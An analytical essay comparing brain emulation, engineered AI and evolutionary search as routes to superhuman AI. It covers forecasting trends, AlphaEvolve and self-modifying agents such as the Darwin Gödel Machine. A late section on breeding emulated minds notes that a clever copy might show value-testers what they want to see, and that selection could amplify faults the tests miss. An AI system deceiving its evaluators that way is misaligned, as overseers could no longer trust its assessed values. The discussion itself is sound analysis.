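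This reply was strong while AI researchers were trying to write intelligence down by hand. It is weaker now, because engineers have found a fairly simple learning method that produces a wide range of abilities from data, without having a theory of intelligence. Tyler's analogy to flight doesn't fit what happened very well, since the Wright brothers understood lift far better than anyone understands how a language model does algebra, but his conclusion has held up better. An emulation would arrive already trained, but Tyler correctly guessed that training could also be quick for a machine whose lessons were on the internet.

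Supporters of emulation can still argue that this method of learning might fail to produce something that brains have, and the flight analogy can't rule that out.

### Who pays for half a mind

Tyler argues that whole brain emulation is hard to fund because it doesn't work yet and so has no applications. He adds that the organisations best placed to pay for machine intelligence, such as search companies, hedge funds and intelligence agencies, want something much larger that does what people can't, rather than a human-sized agent built to control a body.

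Engineered AI can be very useful while it is still unreliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Even so, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at list prices. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are not market prices, since the researchers were judging their employer's own product and weren't paying for it themselves. But it is hard to think of anything a half-finished brain emulation could do that people would give up this much to keep.

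A defender of emulation could answer that its component technologies have buyers. Medicine and neuroscience pay for better brain scanners and neuron models, and patients use artificial ears. Many investors might also join late, because the first complete emulation of a skilled worker would need no training and its owners could copy it at will.

Both points are fair, although the buyers of scanners and implants have little reason to pay for the last step, running a whole-brain emulation. The funding argument is good evidence about which route will get more effort, but it doesn't show that the effort will succeed, because money alone can't solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

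### Several technologies at once

Emulation needs a way to scan a brain in enough detail, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer that can run the model. If any of these is late, emulation will be late too. If each has a 70% chance of being ready by some date, and the chances are independent, there is only a 34% chance that all three will be ready. Engineered AI has no fixed list of required parts, and any one of many possible designs might be enough.

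Hanson's side favors emulation because the list of steps it requires is fixed. Tyler reports their view that the other approaches have less predictable timescales. People can measure how fast scanners and computers are improving, but not how long it will take to discover a new idea. If engineered AI needs one more conceptual breakthrough, with a 30% chance of happening by the same date, then emulation is slightly more likely by that date. The three chances are also unlikely to be independent, because faster computers help with all of the steps.

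The argument depends on whether engineered AI can reach superhuman level by continuing what it already does. In 2010 there was little evidence either way. Since then, both the measurements and the record of dated forecasts have improved.

### How the early dates fared

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that judges can't tell it from a person, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

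Chalmers describes the earlier date as resting on an estimate of when people could emulate a brain, but Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain, which is less demanding. They would study it region by region, work out what each region does to the signals passing through it, and write software that does the same thing by whatever means is convenient. The result would have human abilities without being a copy of any particular person. Copying a person, which he called uploading, also requires the details of that person's own connections. He estimated that software with human abilities would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and uploading about 10¹⁹. His route to human-level AI was therefore closer to neuromorphic AI than to brain emulation.

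Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 no longer looks eccentric. Experts surveyed at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected it around the middle of the century on average, but several forecasts made in 2026 are earlier than Kurzweil's. Progress has not followed the route he described in 2005, however. The leading models learned mostly from text and from practice on problems with checkable answers, and brain scans contributed almost nothing. If his date turns out to be right, that will support his confidence in growing computing power more than his account of how AI would be built.

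Goertzel was bolder, arguing in a 2006 talk that a positive singularity was possible within ten years "if we really, really try". Those ten years have passed, but the forecast is hard to score because he could say that people never really tried. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) estimated that human-level AGI was one to two decades away. The early end of that range has passed, and the late end is 2035. He also thought that the gap between human-level AI and a singularity would be much shorter than Kurzweil's sixteen years. Yudkowsky's extrapolation to 2021 failed, and he later repudiated parts of the essay that contained it.

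Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both based their forecasts on when computers would match the brain's processing power, and assumed that the software would be ready at about that time. The forecasters of 2026 could instead start from measurements of what AI systems do.

### Two measured trends

METR, whose survey of technical workers appeared above, publishes the measure that forecasters use most. It gives AI models a set of tasks, mainly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

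METR measured a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. (METR also made a correction that month that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.) The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months.

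A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings above 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, a model would reach a horizon of one working year in the middle of 2028. This calculation roughly explains the dates of many recent forecasts.

METR itself considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it had few long enough for the best models to fail. When a model solves nearly everything, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The human times for these long tasks are also less reliable, because METR had to estimate them for some tasks that no human tester completed.

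ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a little over one doubling, so it would move a forecast by about five months.

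The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that METR's method assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. Extrapolating the trend to tasks that take weeks requires assuming that the relation won't change slope in a similar way again, in either direction.

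In November METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially.

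The second trend is the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score mentioned above. Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so the research group Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is to compare models tested on different ones. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

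A point on this scale has no natural meaning, but Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%. By that rule, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra amount to more than three doublings in thirteen months, or one about every four months. This agrees with METR's trend but isn't an independent check, because the rule comes from models METR had tested.

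### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group changed its dates several times in 2026, and its stated reasons illustrate how such forecasts work.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. If eight doublings remain, that change alone brings the date forward by a year. He also made a judgement, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year (at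 80% success) rather than three. At four months a doubling, this brings the date forward by another six months.

By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one would. They preferred a new method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extrapolate. A rise in the speed-up from 1.5x to 2x counts as one doubling, because the remainder goes from 0.5 to 1. The new method made the forecasts only slightly earlier.

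The large change came in November, after four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration.

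Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

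That is a big revision to make on one piece of evidence, and outsiders can't inspect most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

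The acceleration has other explanations too. Naam notes that part of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other kinds of spending could still be. The public Epoch index shows no doubling of pace at the frontier, but it could hardly show one yet, because METR's estimate is based on models that Anthropic has not released.

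Others moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, if nobody slows down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

OpenAI and Jack Clark give dates for other events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it set that target itself and could meet it with a system that falls well short of replacing its staff. Clark put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

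| Who, and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Goertzel, 2015 | Human-level AGI | 2025 to 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Median mid-2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
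| OpenAI, 2026 | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best human ones without AI | Probably 2027, absent a slowdown |

All four 2026 entries are about software or AI research. A company could reach any of them while its AI was still worse than a good doctor at diagnosis or a good manager at running a team. The forecasters mostly expect wider abilities to follow soon after, but that depends on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is right and on how far the gains would spread to other kinds of work.

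Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

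### From benchmarks to real research

METR's trend and the Epoch index both come mostly from tasks with a definite right answer. This is partly unavoidable, because a benchmark needs some way to mark answers. Such tasks also favour AI, because developers train models by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the result. So the trends could be accurate and still overstate what AI can do in a job where nobody knows for months whether a decision was right.

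Naam compared the trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the time horizon on real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. An extrapolation from the Epoch index and METR's trend gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work were also doubling every four months, the gap would push the forecasts back by only 20 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than that. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies, so the gap is widening.

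Some of the gap comes from differences in measurement. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert in that area might be up to ten times as fast. The 80% success standard also makes a large difference. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon at 50% success must be around two or three hours. That is far longer than 16 minutes, though still at most a fifth of the spring benchmark figure for Mythos Preview. Between March and October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46%, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers probably also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

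Naam seems right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can do unsupervised. But his data don't show that progress on real work is slow. They cover a few months at one company, and how fast progress looks depends on the success rate one chooses.

The clearest weakness is in judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI in its November update, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it surpassed top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what its user wanted.

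This matters for the date because choosing what to work on is a large part of research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about OpenAI's November figures, reports that the company's specialists said people came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. A researcher who works on the first stage of training said he was still better than the AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

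## The case that machine intelligence can be evolved

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding of minds. If a blind process could do that, people deliberately searching for a way to produce intelligence should be able to do it too, and probably much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in 1976, comparing intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it. Chalmers gives the argument two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and the second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

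In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first uses evolution only as evidence of how hard it is to create intelligence. Since blind selection did it, the problem can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. The second is that people could repeat evolution itself by running genetic algorithms on fast enough computers.

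The first version requires a confidence in engineers that the history of life can't justify. Someone confident enough in them would expect human-level AI even if intelligence had been extremely hard to evolve. The second version requires a lot of computing power. Both assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve, and the fact that we evolved is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

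### Could human intelligence have been a fluke?

Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Whether our existence is still evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on how one should reason from the fact that one exists, which philosophers have not settled.

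Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers of your kind. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. Seeing that your room is one of the first ten therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

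Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the number. Seeing the number cancels that advantage, leaving even odds.

The two rules lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Under self-sampling, every evolved observer sees the same thing in both scenarios, so our existence is not evidence for either. Under self-indication, the scenario where intelligence evolves easily has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so it becomes more likely by the same factor, and hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh that.

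Self-indication would therefore support the evolutionary argument, but it also has the implausible consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Someone who finds that unacceptable has to look at the biological evidence.

### What octopuses and crows show

Under self-sampling, the selection effect hides only the difficulty of the steps that led to us. We were bound to find that our own ancestors had evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that other branches of life had evolved it too.

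The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect their food stores. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools. If evolving this level of intelligence from a worm's nervous system had required extraordinary luck, it would probably have happened only once.

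This leaves several places where the luck could be hiding. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.
- There is a hard step between the intelligence of crows or chimpanzees and that of humans.
- The worm-like ancestor happened to have a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this may only mean that the first species to reach it stops others from doing so. Humans have driven all other hominids extinct and taken over the role of dominant tool-user.

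The timing of evolution gives some information about the second possibility. A step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, all the hard locks take about the same time to open, even if one would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is also about as long as the typical gap between hard locks.

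Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. The chance that a planet that completes *n* hard steps does so within the first 80% of its habitable period is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 21% for seven steps but only about 1% for twenty. Our history therefore probably contains only a few hard steps, and at most one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago.

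The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how unlikely each one was, and a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would be enough to make human intelligence a fluke. The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence normally took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable, and less strange if it normally took far longer and we were among the lucky exceptions.

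Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it, which seems right. Since 2012, progress in AI has provided better evidence of how difficult the problem is. AI systems can now use language and write programs, which crows can't. If there is a hard step between crows and people, engineers have got past at least part of it, although only by training AI on text that people had already written.

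### The cost of running evolution again

Anyone who wants to repeat evolution on a computer needs to know how much computation it would take. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is a computer's speed in operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom assume 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiply by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Repeating a billion years of evolution in one year means running all these neurons a billion times faster than in living animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, an electrically realistic one needs about 1.2 million, and the most detailed needs up to ten thousand times more than the realistic one. Models that treat groups of neurons together could need a hundred to a thousand times less than the simple one.

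From these figures, Shulman and Bostrom get a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom seems too low, because even 1 FLOP/s per neuron would give a total of 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

These are speeds for a one-year run. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the corresponding totals are roughly 3×10³⁸ to 3×10⁵¹ FLOP.

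Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar, direct estimate of the total. She assumed that our typical ancestor since the first neurons was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, their brains together do 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

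Cotra used this "evolution anchor" as one of six estimates of the computing needed to train a transformative model, roughly one that could raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. It is a pessimistic case in which human designers do no better than natural selection. She gave it a weight of about 10%, and put the chance that even more computing would be needed at another 10%.

The largest training run with a published estimate in September 2025 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's anchor is 2×10¹⁴ times as large. If training compute grew fivefold every year, it would close that gap in about 20 years, by early 2046. The table compares this with the growth rate Shulman and Bostrom reported for ordinary computers, a factor of ten every 6.7 years.

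| Estimate of the total | FLOP | Years at fivefold annual growth | Years at the slower hardware rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, bottom of range | 3×10³⁸ | 17 | 79 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 96 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, top of range | 3×10⁵¹ | 35 | 166 |

Fivefold growth almost certainly can't last 20 years. Much of it comes from companies spending more on each run. At the slower rate in the table, better hardware would supply only a factor of about a thousand over 20 years, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 200 billion to supply the rest. Even if a large run cost only a million dollars today, the last one would cost more than a thousand times the world's annual output. Forecasters have underestimated this kind of growth before, but no error of that kind would make 20 years of it affordable. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox found in 2025 that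 Cotra's estimate of the annual growth in effective compute was too low.

Repeating evolution could also take more computation than Cotra's figure, which counts only what happens inside brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the animals would also need an environment, and that simulating it could take far more computation than the simple environments used to train AI. If so, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not an upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom agree that simulating a physically exact world would be infeasible, but they doubt that it is necessary. An artificial environment that tests abstract reasoning might be better for evolving intelligence than a copy of the Cambrian sea.

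### Why a directed search could need far less

Much of natural selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Greater intelligence often gave no net advantage, because large brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could test only for the abilities that matter and measure them more reliably than survival does. Cotra adds that animal populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

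Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much all this would save. It might be 5, 10, or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted it would be enough to make the second argument work.

Existing AI suggests that developing intelligence can take vastly less computation than evolution used. By Cotra's figures, our ancestors' nervous systems performed 5×10²⁶ FLOP every 50 seconds, yet training runs of about that size have produced systems that can program and do advanced mathematics. The comparison is uneven because these systems learned from human writing, so they started with the results of evolution and several thousand years of culture. They also owe most of their abilities to ordinary neural network training, not evolutionary search. The comparison is therefore good evidence that nobody needs to repeat evolution to get useful AI, but it doesn't show that an evolutionary search could have found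 such systems with so little computation.

### Evolution with a language model inside

Researchers still use evolutionary search, but in the best-known recent systems a language model that has already learned to program suggests the variations, which used to be random. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to 2023 work by Lehman and colleagues, which used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

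Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, works like this:

1. A person supplies a simple working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with some others to serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model suggests specific edits to the parent.
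4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it. It tries easy tests first, so that bad programs don't waste much computing time.
5. The new program joins the database with its score, and the process repeats.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a search that only alters the best program so far can stop finding improvements.

One task was to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers, or matrices, with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method that took fewer, worked for ordinary or complex numbers, and also extended to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. It also sped up the training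 of the language model it runs on, a small example of AI improving AI.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of search to the program that makes the improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

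The experiment began with one coding agent, built from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools. In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. The parent analysed logs of its test results, proposed a new feature, and added it to its own code. The modified agent then attempted a set of programming tasks. It joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if its score had fallen.

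The process ran for 80 rounds over about two weeks. The best agent it produced solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best.

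Gains tapered off quickly when the original agent wrote all the modifications, so having better agents write them helped. Progress was also worse when the system always built on its latest version. The score dropped twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, and a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line of agents.

The language model never changed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model and changing the rules for choosing parents to later work. The experiment therefore shows that selection can find much better ways to use an existing model, but it provides little evidence about whether selection could produce a better model. The new tools also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19%.

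Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by how well their whole family lines do, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents, and extends the search beyond programming. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this brought gains in several fields. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a search like AlphaEvolve's to study how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. In October, *AgenticEvolve* (2026) presented a search in which persistent agents design and run experiments.

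If this kind of search produced the first superhuman AI, the result would still count as engineered AI, because engineers train the language model by ordinary methods and people decide what the search should reward. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model, and that it needs only thousands of suggestions, while an earlier system with small models needed millions. These searches need a score that a computer can calculate, so they do best on the kinds of problems where other AI is already strong.

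### Breeding better uploads

Selection could also start from a working brain emulation, if one existed. Researchers could make a thousand copies, alter each one slightly, for instance by adding neurons or changing how easily connections strengthen, and give them the same tests. They would then copy the best one and repeat the process, without needing to understand why the alteration had worked. This would partly address Chalmers's doubt about whether people could improve an emulation beyond the human level. It would also avoid most of the computation needed to repeat evolution, because the search would begin with a human mind.

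If one alteration in a thousand raised ability by 1%, combining a hundred such improvements would multiply ability by about 2.7 and take about 100,000 tests. If each test took a month of the copy's experience, the tests would total more than 8,000 years of emulated life. Most of the copies would be no better than the original, and many would be brain-damaged. If emulations are conscious, this would be a horrifying way to do research.

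Another objection is that the tests reward ability, and nothing in them preserves the values of the person whose brain was scanned. If each successful alteration had a 1% chance of noticeably changing those values, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such change in a hundred successful alterations. Selection might also favor certain changes, since a copy that cared more about winning than about other people might well score higher. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern that repeated selection in their own system could amplify any fault the tests miss.

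The owners could also test for values, with unaltered copies of the original person judging the results. That would help catch obvious changes, but a sufficiently clever copy might work out what the judges wanted to see. One of the main attractions of emulation is that the first superhuman minds would have human values, and each round of selection would make that less certain.

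## The case that brain emulation arrives first

In the best-known argument for emulation, *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if designing an intelligent system from scratch were one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Computers would then match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence, and the only way to get such a mind onto a computer would be to copy an existing one. Which comes first therefore depends on how hard it is to copy a mind and how hard it is to design one, and Hanson has argued about both.

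### Moving a program without understanding it

Hanson relies on the comparison with old software that Tyler attacked. In his version, programmers who move a program to a new computer need to understand only the language it was written in. For a brain, researchers would pick out small units, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, and learn how each unit's state changes when other units signal to it. They would then take one person's brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to any input much as the original brain would, even if the researchers don't know how a brain produces a thought.

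He thinks a good enough model must exist because ordinary physics and chemistry are finite and local, and because the model need not be exact, since brains tolerate small disturbances. But he grants that it may be hard to find, and that a near miss could be useless. For example, a model that got the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

In an interview published as *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that a partial understanding can be enough, a similar point to the one he made with his example of artificial ears. To build an emulation, engineers would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why that produces intelligence at higher levels of organisation.

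Modelling each type of brain cell requires much less understanding than a theory of intelligence would, but it is still difficult. A programmer who moves software to another machine can look up the rules of the language, whereas neuroscientists have to discover the rules for each type of cell by experiment, including those for the slow changes involved in learning. This also weakens Hanson's claim that progress towards emulation is easier to track than progress towards engineered AI. Of the three technologies emulation needs, computers and scanners can be tracked by price and speed, but cell models can't, because researchers often learn what a model lacks only when it fails. At least one step towards emulation is therefore about as hard to predict as a breakthrough in AI.

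Hanson's second argument is that systems that have spent a long time adapting to their surroundings are hard to replace. His examples are bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes. A government that dislikes its legal code nearly always amends it rather than replacing it, because thousands of contracts and court decisions already fit the old one. The human mind is among the most intricately adapted systems known, and the world economy has adapted to it. He therefore expects a new kind of mind that inherits this detail to beat one whose makers have to invent substitutes for it.

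Language models don't fit this argument well, because much of their detail came from human writing rather than from their makers or a scanned brain. Hanson may have been right that the first system to succeed would inherit its detail from humans, but wrong that the detail would come from brain scans.

### Five to ten per cent in twenty years

Hanson's evidence that designing a mind is hard comes mostly from asking people in the field. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then NASA, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in the previous twenty years his area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that at current rates the rest would probably take at least a century,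 "and maybe a great many centuries".

At that pace, reaching human-level AI would take 200 to 400 years in total. Twenty of those years had already passed, so it would arrive between about 2192 and 2392.

Over the next five years he asked researchers in other subfields the same question. He asked about each field as it was defined twenty years earlier, because people looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. The forecasting research group AI Impacts lists the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which it later extended. The last column below shows when each subfield would reach human level if its pace of progress stayed constant.

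| Researcher | Subfield | Year asked | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not recorded | 2093 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Past human level | Not recorded | Already passed |
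| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster | 2196 |

Faltings and Rossi work on closely related problems, yet one thought machines had passed people decades ago and the other thought they had come a tenth of the way to human level. Cardie also estimated twice as much progress in language as Kautz did three years later. The percentages seem to depend heavily on what each person meant by human level.

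These estimates also depend on who answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's sample and to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that included a similar question. Counting from 2020, the median answer puts human-level AI 372 years away in Hanson's sample and 36 years away among 107 answers from the 2016 survey. Much of the difference comes from experience, since Hanson asked only people with twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the eight people with that much experience implied 142 years, while those with less than ten years implied 24.

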